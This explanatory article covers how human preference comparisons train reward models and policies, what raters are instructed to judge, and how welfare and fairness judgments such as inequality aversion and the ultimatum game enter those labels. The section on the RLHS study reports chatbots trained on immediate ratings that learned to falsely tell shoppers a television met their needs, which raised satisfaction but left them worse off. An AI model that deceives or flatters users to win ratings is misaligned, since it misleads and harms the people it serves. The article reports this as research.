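# What human raters judge in AI preference comparisons, and how fairness judgments enter reward models

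## How comparisons between answers become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems, mostly language models, on people's judgments about which of two responses is better. A rater reads both responses and records a choice. The developer collects thousands of these preference comparisons and uses them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a single score. The developer then trains the AI system to produce responses that score highly. RLHF is useful where nobody can check an answer against a known solution, as with a story, a piece of advice or a plan that affects several people.

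What a rater means by "better" is often unclear. Take three plans that affect the same two people, with benefits in the same units throughout:

| Plan | First person | Second person | Total | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

A rater sees two of the plans and has to say which is better, and the developer receives only that choice. Between A and B, someone who adds up the benefits picks A. Someone who wants equal shares picks B, but so does someone who doesn't object to inequality itself and looks only at how the worse-off person fares. B gives both people more than C does, so most raters should prefer it, though a rater who cared only about equality would have no reason to pick either. A rater who picks C over A gives up a third of the total benefit.

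### From a choice to a score

The developer starts with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating answers people wrote. The developer gives it a prompt (a user's request), collects two different responses and shows both to a rater. The usual reason for working with comparisons is that choosing between two answers is far easier than composing a perfect one, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026). Many rating forms also ask how much better the winner is. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces these grades to a winner and a loser before training.

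The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with one change. Engineers remove the final layer, which would predict the next word, and put in a layer that outputs a number. To fit that number to the raters' choices they need an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It states that the chance of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their scores. If $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses and $r$ is the score, then

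$$P(y_1 \text{ chosen over } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, the probability that a rater will choose either one is one half. A wider gap brings the probability of choosing the higher-scoring answer closer to 1. Suppose a reward model gives plan B a score of 1.2 and plan A a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts that a rater will choose B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.69.

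Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices. For $n$ comparisons, with $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser of each, the quantity to minimise is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

In the example, a rater who chooses B adds 0.37 to the loss, and a rater who chooses A adds 1.17. Choosing A, the less likely choice, also changes the scores more, in a ratio of 0.69 to 0.31, and the opposing changes cancel out when 69 of every 100 raters choose B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences.

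A score therefore has no meaning on its own. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the predictions, as Liu and colleagues point out, so plan B's 1.2 does not measure benefit or anything else. The gap between two scores is also ambiguous. A gap of 0.8 fits a hundred raters who each pick the higher-scored plan about 69% of the time. It fits equally well 69 raters who always want equal shares and 31 who always want the larger total, because the model gives each plan a single score whichever standard a rater uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* acknowledges that the Bradley–Terry model is useful because it gives a simple loss, and that it does not capture every source of variation in people's preferences.

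### From the score to the policy

The developer now uses the reward model to train the policy, the AI system that will answer users. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Without a brake this tends to go wrong. The reward model is an imperfect copy of the raters, and a policy that drifts far enough from its starting point can find responses that exploit the imperfections. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting:

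$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The exact solution is to multiply each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\tau}$ and then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

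That solution can exaggerate the majority preference among raters. Suppose the starting model recommends A and B equally often, and B scores 0.8 higher. At $\tau = 1$ the trained policy recommends B 69% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer B. At $\tau = 0.2$ it recommends B 98% of the time. Real training runs approximate the solution and often stop early, so these figures illustrate the direction of the effect but do not predict its size.

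Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the winning and losing responses, without a separate reward model. In the exact solution, the best policy multiplies the starting probabilities by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales them, so $\tau \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ can replace $r$ in the loss above. The rescaling factor is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. DPO still uses the raters' labels and the Bradley–Terry assumption, so anything unclear in what raters meant by "better" still passes into the policy.

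### What raters are told

Buyers of preference data agree on detailed instructions with the firms that employ the raters, and according to Lambert, people outside the laboratory normally don't see them. Research projects are more open. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a test bed for cheap experiments on learning from feedback and prints the raters' instructions in full. Raters had to consider whether each response was helpful, whether its language sounded natural, whether its claims were accurate, and which response appealed to their own aesthetics. The list is open-ended, and the last line tells raters to decide "based on your judgment and based on your own preference".

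The five student authors set part of the standard through hiring. They first labelled a shared set of pairs themselves, then kept the 16 raters who agreed with them most on 25 test questions. Even so, two human raters agreed on only about 66% of pairs. Raters chose the longer response 62% of the time and the response with a list 69% of the time, though they were not instructed to favour either.

Guidelines have since become much stricter. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the guidelines NVIDIA used for over 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters. Each rater scores both responses from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness before ranking them. Raters consider helpfulness first, and the difference in helpfulness scores determines the strength of the preference, so "much better" requires a difference of at least two points.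 They then consider instruction-following and factual accuracy, followed by clarity, and may use length and complexity only to break ties. Raters may search the web but may not consult an AI model. They flag and skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice and for unsafe content, including hate speech and stereotyping.

Suppose a user asks whether to adopt plan A or plan B. One response recommends A and the other recommends B, but both are clearly written and get the sums right. The guideline doesn't cover the difference between them, so the rater has to use their own standard. NVIDIA's filtering may then remove the comparison. Three to five people rate each pair on a scale from −3 to 3, and NVIDIA keeps the three ratings that are closest together. If those three span more than two points, it drops the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone missed an important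 point. A sharp disagreement about fairness would also produce a spread that wide.

Raters also wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice. Wang and colleagues searched these notes for words related to their five qualities and found correctness in 49.4% of them, clarity in 49.5% and length in 31.2%. They searched only for those qualities, so their counts don't measure how often raters considered fairness or what people deserve.

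Some studies from 2026 again have raters judge by personal preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember facts about their users, had 87 people compare responses to their own past queries and "judge purely on which response you would prefer to receive as a user". Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and chose the same side 68% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first answered "much better", but only 58.6% where they had answered "slightly better". The group was small, but its inconsistency fits the caution in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that preference labels are judgments people make under instructions and time pressure, and that a rater may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

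Other projects ask raters for more than a choice. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), raters first assess each response separately for factual grounding, safety and format, then compare the two overall. These assessments narrow down the possible reasons for a choice, but only among the listed qualities.

### Responses, courses of action and outcomes

In RLHF, raters usually compare written responses rather than directly comparing outcomes, such as how plans A and B would divide benefits between people. In the formulas above, $y$ is a piece of text, and Liu and colleagues treat the whole response as the system's action and the prompt as its situation. A rater may prefer the response that recommends A because its explanation is better or because the other response contains an error. Two responses that both recommend B can receive very different scores even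 though they favor the same division of benefits.

Developers have also begun to collect preferences over what AI agents do. An agent is a system that carries out tasks in a series of steps, and it leaves a record of them. A rater who compares two of these records sees the steps but often has to guess at the consequences. If one agent carries out plan A and another carries out plan B, the rater may be judging the resulting shares, whether the agent stayed within its instructions, or just how tidy the work was. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) separates some of these judgments for agents that handle personal information. Raters choose between two responses, mark whether each one leaks something sensitive or omits something the task needed, and write down their reasons.

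Studies of how people divide benefits between others mostly concern outcomes. They are relevant to reward models only to the extent that the responses or actions being compared differ in what people receive.

### Human comparisons in 2026

Developers no longer need raters for every task. A program can check a mathematical answer or run code, and the result can serve as the reward. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a single training stage that combines such checks with RLHF, sending each sample to a checker or a reward model depending on the task. Where no check is possible, *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies preference comparisons and rubrics as the two dominant forms of feedback. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria that a judge, often another AI model, uses to mark the response.

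AI models also produce preference labels. Dubois and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another (65% versus 66%), and their simulated labels cost about a fiftieth as much as human ones. In *TaP* (2025), several language models do all the labelling. They judge each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, because models tend to favour whichever response is in a particular position.

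Human choices still enter many of these systems, often indirectly. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a generative reward model, a language model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before it scores and ranks them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a similar judge trained on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 comparisons, a selection of votes from the public Arena website, and synthetic safety examples. During policy training, the Cascade 2 judge compares every pair of responses to a prompt. Sixteen responses would make 120 pairs, so a fixed set of human choices can influence a far larger number of machine judgments. Rubrics can also depend on human preferences. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a model learns to write marking criteria for research reports, and it is trained mainly on whether the criteria pick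 out the report that people preferred.

Users of finished products also supply comparisons. OpenAI, for example, has shown ChatGPT users two responses side by side. Nobody trains or supervises these raters, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes estimating how attentive each one is from how often they favour the response from the stronger of two models.

The leading laboratories reveal much less. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic confirms that it pays workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Its description of this work does not give the number of comparisons or explain how they are used in training. Leading laboratories clearly still use human comparisons, but outsiders cannot tell how much of a model's behaviour those comparisons account for.

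There is some evidence that AI labels lack information that people's own choices contain. On 291 pairs where users had a clear favourite, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that an AI judge predicted the user's choice 59.6% of the time and that existing reward models averaged 58.8%, both close to the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer. A model fitted to other users' choices reached 72.8%. The AI judges also favoured responses that drew on the user's personal history far more often than the users did.

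## Welfare: better for someone, better overall, or merely preferred

A rater asked which of two responses is better may choose the one that leaves the user better off, the one that is better overall for everyone it affects, or the one they would rather have. The first two depend on welfare, meaning how well things go for a person or group. The rater's preference may follow someone's welfare or have little to do with it.

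In the earlier example, plan A gives the first person 10 and the second person 2, while plan B gives each person 5. A is better for the user if the user is the first person, and B is better if the user is the second. If the units measure welfare, A is better overall because its total is 12 and B's is 10. A rater could still prefer either plan. They may prefer B because they can imagine being the second person, or because large gaps bother them.

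The readings also lead to different judgments when an answer pleases the user now but harms them later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution when none of the three on offer has it. One chatbot admits this, and another claims that two of them do. The false answer seems to solve the shopper's problem, so a rater who reads only the conversation may well prefer it. The honest answer is better for the shopper, who would otherwise pay for the wrong television. To judge which answer is better overall, a rater would also have to consider the effect on the seller, who gains from a sale and loses from a return, but the conversation contains no information about either.

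Rating instructions use different standards for which response is better. AlpacaFarm told its raters to go by their own preference, while NVIDIA's guidelines put helpfulness to the user first. Neither asked raters to add up the effects on everyone.

### Personal and impartial preferences

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished two kinds of preference. A person's ordinary preferences are what they actually prefer, for any reason. Their ethical preferences are those they would have if they considered only the good of society, with no special regard for their own place in it. Harsanyi later called these personal preferences and moral preferences. A personal preference need not be selfish. It can reflect affection for a relative or a grudge, or it can be an external preference, which is a preference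 about what other people should get.

To find the impartial preference, Harsanyi asks people to choose as though they had an equal chance of being in anyone's position. Plan A then gives them an even chance of getting 10 or 2, which averages 6. B averages 5 and C averages 4. If the units measure welfare, an impartial person picks A, and more generally ranks options by the average welfare of everyone involved. The mathematics alone also allows some people to count for more than others. But as the post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* explains, Harsanyi thought he didn't need a separate assumption of equality, because the equal chance of being each person already supplies it.

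The person choosing must also set aside their own tastes. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi traces this standpoint to Adam Smith, who identified morality with the view of an impartial but sympathetic observer. Under the requirement of sympathy, which Heath (1988) compares to the Golden Rule, the observer must judge what happens to people by those people's own wants. A rater who hates risk would fail this requirement by marking down a bold career plan for a user who enjoys risk, even if the rater had no stake in the outcome.

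An impartial rater who cares only about total welfare can still choose plan B. Suppose the units are payments, and each person's welfare rises with the logarithm of the payment, so that an extra unit helps a poor person more than a rich one. Average welfare is then higher under B (about 1.61) than under A (about 1.50). A vote for B is therefore weak evidence that the rater values equality for its own sake, unless the comparison specifies what the numbers mean.

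Harsanyi measures welfare by people's choices between gambles, but his critics object that willingness to gamble need not show how well a person's life is going. A cautious rater who imagines an equal chance of being either person may choose B to avoid the 2, without believing that B does more good. Observers may also compare benefits between people differently, so each can apply Harsanyi's method correctly and still reach a different ranking. Asking raters to be impartial removes one source of disagreement, but they may still differ in how cautious they are and how they compare benefits.

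Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), distinguishes actual preferences, which a person shows in choices and statements, from informed preferences, which the person would have with all the relevant information and after making full use of it. The misled shopper has an actual preference for buying the television, but not an informed one. A rater who reads only the conversation is in much the same position as the shopper.

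### Judgments before and after the consequences

Liang and colleagues express this difference as two ways of estimating how well things will go for a user after a conversation:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

$s$ is the state of the world, such as what the television can really do, and $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation. $EU(s,z)$ is the benefit the user can expect from what they go on to do. The formulas differ only in the probabilities they use for $s$. Foresight uses the user's beliefs $b$, which the chatbot has just influenced, while hindsight uses the probabilities $P_W$ from a separate model of the world, which isn't given the chatbot's answer.

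For the shopping task, buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1. Suppose a false answer leaves the shopper 90% sure that the cheapest television has 8K resolution. The shopper then expects buying it to score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but it actually scores −1. A chatbot trained on feedback given straight after the conversation can therefore gain from raising false hopes, while one trained on hindsight feedback gains nothing from them. The world model may contain errors, but the chatbot's answer cannot influence them.

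Liang and colleagues trained chatbots both ways, on 10,000 comparisons for each of three advice tasks. A large language model served as the evaluator and simulated the outcomes. With immediate feedback, satisfaction in the simulated shop rose during training while the real benefit fell below zero.

They then recruited 200 people online for ten shopping scenarios. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and questioned one of the two chatbots about features and prices. Participants then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. After buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

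| Feedback used in training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Real benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Participants rated the two chatbots about equally before they knew the outcome. The average participant who used the first chatbot did worse than someone who bought nothing, and its immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with real benefit (p = 0.47). Flattery can also raise immediate satisfaction, but here the ratings fell when people found out about the product.

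Within a setting built to make the difference clear, the result is strong evidence that a satisfied user is not always better off. The experimenters assigned each shopper's requirement, so they also decided what counted as good for the shopper, and nobody had to live with the purchase. Participants rated single conversations and did not compare pairs, while the comparisons used in training came from an AI judge. A second rating that rises after a good purchase is evidence of welfare in the first sense, better for the user, but it doesn't measure how the purchase affected anyone else.

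Rating advice in hindsight can reward luck. Suppose a chatbot advises someone to buy a lottery ticket that costs 1 unit and has a 1 in 100 chance of winning 50. The buyer loses half a unit on average, but if the ticket wins, a rater who sees the result may consider the advice excellent. Averaging over many simulated draws would correct this, but the rater sees only one outcome.

### A good outcome or a good decision

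Research on reinforcement learning has formulas that separate the result from the decision. In Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, the objects that people compare are short stretches of behaviour, each made up of a series of actions. The partial return of a stretch $\sigma$ is the sum of the rewards collected along it:

$$\text{partial return}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{|\sigma|-1} r_t$$

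Regret measures how far the actions fell short of the best ones available:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{|\sigma|-1} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

$V^*(s_t)$ is the average total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from state $s_t$ onward. $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the same quantity when the first action has to be $a_t$. If $a_t$ is the best action, the two are equal and the regret is zero. Buying the lottery ticket has a regret of 0.5 whether or not it wins, because keeping the money would have earned 0.5 more on average. Its partial return is 49 after a win and −1 after a loss.

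Either quantity can take the place of the score in the Bradley–Terry model, with the higher partial return or the lower regret favoured.

Partial return and regret can disagree even when outcomes are deterministic. Suppose a vehicle is six moves from its destination. Each move earns −1, arrival earns 50, and each coin earns 1 and can be collected only once. On the first path, the vehicle drives three moves toward the destination. It has earned −3 and can still earn 47, for a total of 44, which is the best possible. On the second path, it drives three moves the wrong way and picks up two coins. It has earned −1, more than on the first path, but it can still earn at most 41, for a total of 40. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who follows partial return picks the second path with probability 0.88, while a rater who follows regret picks the first with probability 0.98.

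A third measure, the change in expected return, adds the rewards collected so far to the best expected return still available, then subtracts the best expected return available at the start. It gives the same ranking as regret when outcomes don't depend on chance, but otherwise luck affects the score. For example, buying a winning lottery ticket scores 49 even though buying it was a mistake.

### Changing the question

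Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether rewording the question could move raters from one of these judgments to another. They recruited people online and taught them a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid of roads. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. Everyone learned the rewards beforehand, so the researchers knew which path each formula favoured. Each person then compared 50 pairs of short paths.

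One group saw the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" and the others saw a question meant to steer them toward one formula. A second version of the game added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. The table gives the share of choices that matched the formula each new question was meant to encourage.

| Question | Formula it targets | People per group | Match under neutral question | Match under new question |
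|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (with tunnels) | Regret | 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |
| "Which path do you prefer to start with?" (with tunnels) | Change in expected return | 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |

Only the question about immediate outcomes had a significant effect in the intended direction (p = 0.016 for the share of matching choices). The question about decision-making had no such effect in either version of the game. A separate measure, the probability of the choices under the regret formula, improved slightly in the version without tunnels, but this was also far from significant (p = 0.69). The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" had the unintended effect of making choices fit regret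 significantly better, by the same kind of measure.

This evidence is weak. In the first version of the game, the researchers excluded 33 of 60 people, mostly because they failed a comprehension test or preferred a path that ended in a collision with a sheep. The statistical tests also count choices rather than people. Each person made about 50 choices, so one person's habits could explain much of a difference between groups of nine.

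When people answered the neutral question about which path they preferred, their answers matched regret much more often than partial return, 69.9% against 54.8%. They were evidently considering more than the points already collected. In the version without tunnels, however, the path with the least regret is also the one with the best possible final total, so these answers don't show whether people were judging the decision or the result they expected.

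Stronger interventions worked better. In one experiment, the researchers showed people the partial return or the regret of each path and asked which path showed better behaviour. Matches rose from 48.6% to 75.3% for partial return and from 55.9% to 75.8% for regret, with 39 and 43 people in the two groups and 42 in a control group. In another experiment, with ten people per group, they taught people one of the rules, gave them practice with corrections, and then asked a question that named the rule's measure. Matches rose from 53.7% to 75.5% for partial return and from 68.8% to 75.4% for regret. All four increases were significant. However, real developers couldn't display the measures because they don't know the true rewards in advance.

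Training carried over less reliably. When people learned the rule in the delivery game and then judged paths in a spaceship game, the share of judgments matching partial return rose from 60.0% to 86.3%, while the share matching regret stayed at about 73%. The people taught regret found it harder to concentrate and felt less able to work out the measure.

In the delivery game, people trained on partial return mostly followed the rule, though they rated their agreement with it at an average of only 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.3 for those trained on regret. This fits the researchers' aim of changing how people express their preferences without changing what they value. It also means that a developer who trains raters thoroughly may collect consistent labels for a standard the raters don't fully share.

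Better agreement with a formula didn't always produce a better reward model. In the game without tunnels, rewards learned from the reworded questions led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the neutral question. But after training on partial return, the learned rewards performed poorly, apparently because the comparisons included too few paths that reached the destination early. Performance improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons that included such paths.

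The experiment is more relevant to AI agents than to ordinary chatbots. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most language-model training treats each response as a single step, where the difference between these formulas largely disappears. They did not ask raters whose welfare a path served, so they did not test the effect of asking "which is better for the user?" instead of "which is better for everyone?"

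### A precedent from health measurement

Health researchers have faced the same choice of question on a far larger scale. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health the world's population loses to each illness and injury. To compare deaths with non-fatal conditions, it gives each condition a disability weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death). A year lived with a condition of weight 0.2 counts as a fifth of a year lost.

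The weights published in 1996 were based partly on person trade-offs by health professionals. In a person trade-off, a respondent decides how many people a programme would have to spare from a condition to do as much good as saving a given number of lives. If sparing ten people from a condition does as much good as preventing one death, the condition's weight is 0.1. According to *Disability Weights*, a post on the method, a panel in Geneva first agreed on weights for 22 conditions and then weighted several hundred others by comparing them with those 22.

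A trade-off between groups is also a judgment about who should get help. Two people may agree about how bad deafness is and still give different numbers because one of them thinks saving lives should come first. *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) replaced the trade-off with a simpler question for the 2010 study. Respondents read short descriptions of two imaginary people with different conditions and said which was healthier.

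Salomon and colleagues chose the word "healthier" to measure loss of health rather than loss of welfare. The same illness can do more damage to someone's life in a country without health insurance, so they expected judgments of health to vary less between societies than judgments of welfare. They interviewed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and surveyed 16,328 more online. Together, the surveys covered 220 conditions. Each survey's results correlated with the pooled results at 0.9 or higher, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75.

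The method resembles that of a reward model. Salomon and colleagues used the paired choices to fit a score to each condition, with a normal curve where the Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic one. As with reward models, the choices determined only the differences between scores, so they could not establish which score was equivalent to death. To place the scores on the scale from 0 to 1, the researchers asked some online respondents to compare the total health benefits of programmes that saved lives or prevented disease. They therefore returned to comparisons between groups of people for 30 of the conditions, but now asked about health benefits.

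Nord (2013), in *Disability weights in the Global Burden of Disease 2010*, objected that "healthier" has no clear meaning when conditions differ in kind. A respondent comparing a blind person with a person in constant back pain has to decide alone how to weigh sight against freedom from pain. Nord also argued that the study overstated agreement between countries. High correlations are easier to obtain when many pairs compare a severe condition with a mild one, because people would choose the same answer under almost any standard.

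The weights show that the narrower question leaves out some losses of welfare. Secondary infertility, the inability to have another child, received a weight below 0.01, in the same range as mild anaemia. That is understandable as a judgment of physical health, but the loss of welfare could be very large for a couple who badly want another child.

Later surveys have kept the paired format. In *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, which covers four European countries, 82% of 172 weights fell within the uncertainty ranges of the 2010 study. Some of the other weights differed substantially. Symptomatic HIV that has not developed into AIDS, for example, had a weight of 0.351 in the European study and 0.186 in the 2010 study. In *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, Haagsma and Charalampous (2024) used paired comparisons to survey 3,994 people and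 describe the answers as "health state preferences". That phrase brings back the ambiguity the 2010 question was meant to remove, since a respondent can consider one person healthier and still prefer to have the other's condition.

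## Fairness: when raters favour equal shares and reject unfair offers

A concern for total welfare can explain a vote for plan B (5 and 5) over plan A (10 and 2), but it less easily explains a vote for plan C (4 and 4) over A. If welfare rises with the logarithm of the payment, as assumed earlier, C's average welfare is about 1.39, below A's 1.50. A rater who still picks C either thinks that extra units lose their value even faster than that, or is making a fairness judgment. A fairness judgment concerns whether shares or treatment are as they should be between people, apart from how much good a plan does in total.

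### What raters may mean by "fair"

Equality of shares means everyone should get the same amount, and a smaller gap is better than a larger one. Priority to the worst off means a benefit counts for more the less its recipient has. In its extreme form, only the smallest share counts. A fair procedure is an acceptable way of deciding who gets what, whatever shares result, such as a coin toss or a rule that applies to everyone.

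Two more cases help separate these ideas. In one, plan D gives the first person 9 and the second person 6. In the other, plan A goes ahead, but someone must still decide which person gets the 10, either by tossing a coin or by favouring a friend.

| Choice | Total benefit | Equal shares | Priority to the worst off | Fair procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 2) or C (4, 4) | A | C | C | Shares don't settle it |
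| B (5, 5) or C (4, 4) | B | No preference | B | Shares don't settle it |
| B (5, 5) or D (9, 6) | D | B | D | Shares don't settle it |
| A by coin toss or A by favouritism | No preference | No preference | No preference | Coin toss |

A rater who judges by equality of shares prefers B to D, even though both people get less under B. Critics call this levelling down. A rater who gives priority to the worst off never has to level down, because taking something from the better-off person doesn't help the worse-off one.

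The coin toss leaves the gap at 8, so a rater who looks only at shares has no reason to care about the toss. A rater who cares about procedure may accept plan A after a fair toss but object to it when a manager gives the 10 to a friend. That rater's choices would look inconsistent in preference data unless the developer also recorded how the decision was made.

### How much benefit to give up for equality

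Raters can value equal shares without ignoring the total. A simple way to express this is to subtract the gap between the two shares, multiplied by a weight $w$, from the total:

$$\text{score} = \text{total} - w \times \text{gap}$$

Plan A then scores $12 - 8w$, while B scores 10 and C scores 8 because neither has a gap. B scores higher than A when $w$ exceeds 1/4, and C does when $w$ exceeds 1/2. Two choices therefore narrow down the weight of a rater who follows this formula. Someone who picks B over A but A over C has a weight between 1/4 and 1/2, and someone who picks C over A has a weight above 1/2.

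With two people and a weight of exactly 1, the total minus the gap equals twice the smaller share, so the formula gives the same ranking as the extreme form of priority to the worst off. An extra unit for the better-off person lowers the score only if the weight is above 1. A rater needs a weight above 5/3 to pick B over D. Comparisons between A, B and C can't distinguish a rater who dislikes gaps from one who cares about the worse-off person.

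Economists use a similar formula for people who receive one of the shares themselves. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that a person $i$ who gets $x_i$ while another person gets $x_j$ values the outcome as

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - \beta_i \max(x_i - x_j,\, 0)$$

Here $\alpha_i$ measures how much the person minds getting less than the other, and $\beta_i$ how much they mind getting more. Fehr and Schmidt assume $\beta_i$ is below 1 and no larger than $\alpha_i$. If both people have the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the sum of the two people's values is the total minus $(\alpha + \beta)$ times the gap, which is the earlier formula with $w = \alpha + \beta$.

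Researchers usually measure this dislike of inequality with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers a way to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, both get their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything.

Suppose the proposer offers 3 units out of 10 and keeps 7. The gap is 4, so accepting is worth $3 - 4\alpha$ to the responder. Rejecting is worth 0, so the responder rejects when $\alpha$ exceeds 3/4. The same calculation gives a threshold of 1/8 for an offer of 1, 1/3 for an offer of 2, and 2 for an offer of 4.

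Under this formula, responders should never reject an offer that favours them. An offer of 9 out of 10 is worth $9 - 8\beta$, so rejecting it requires a $\beta$ above 9/8, which Fehr and Schmidt rule out. The experiment in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* included such offers, along with others that gave the responder as little as a tenth. Responders answered offers before and after a learning phase, and the experimenters conclude that people can learn both kinds of aversion from other people's preferences. If so, a rater's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are not fixed.

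A rejected offer is in one respect better evidence of a fairness judgment than a vote for plan B, because neither concern for total welfare nor priority for the worst off can explain it. When a responder rejects an offer of 3 out of 10, the responder loses 3 and the proposer loses 7. This lowers the total and leaves the responder, who was already worse off, with nothing. The responder may want equal shares, but may also want to punish a greedy proposer, which is closer to a judgment about what the proposer deserves.

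### Playing the game for an AI that learns

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, note that responders in past experiments tended to reject offers below about 30% of the sum. They ran two preregistered experiments to test whether people reject more offers when an AI will learn from their choices.

The first involved 217 people recruited online, and the researchers analysed data from 213 of them. Everyone played the responder for 24 rounds, with $10 to divide in each. The proposer was an AI in half the rounds and another person in the other half. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers classed anything up to $3 as unfair. They told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a follow-up session. This group saw a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" in every round. The 103 people in the control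 group also expected a follow-up session but were told nothing about training.

The second experiment split the training group in two. Some participants again expected to face the AI themselves, while others learned that only other people would face it.

| Group | People | Who would face the AI | Rejection of unfair offers compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, training | 110 | The participant | Higher (p = 0.01) |
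| Experiment 2, training for self | 127 | The participant | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Experiment 2, training for others | 107 | Other people | Higher (p < 0.001) |

Treiman and colleagues chart the acceptance rates without stating the percentages. Their test statistics and group sizes imply differences of roughly 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment, and 0.62 and 0.69 in the second, where the control group had 101 people. These are small to medium effects by the usual conventions.

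The two training groups in the second experiment rejected unfair offers about equally often (p = 0.69), so people who had nothing to gain from the AI trained it just as strictly. Both groups also rejected more of the offers that the researchers classed as fair, probably because of the $4 offers. In the first experiment, training made no difference to how often people rejected fair offers.

Rejecting unfair offers cost participants real money, but very little. The researchers drew one round at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it, so rejecting $3 cost 15 cents if that round was drawn and nothing otherwise. If all six amounts were equally common, someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up 5 cents on average. The researchers point out that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so the effect might shrink or disappear with larger sums.

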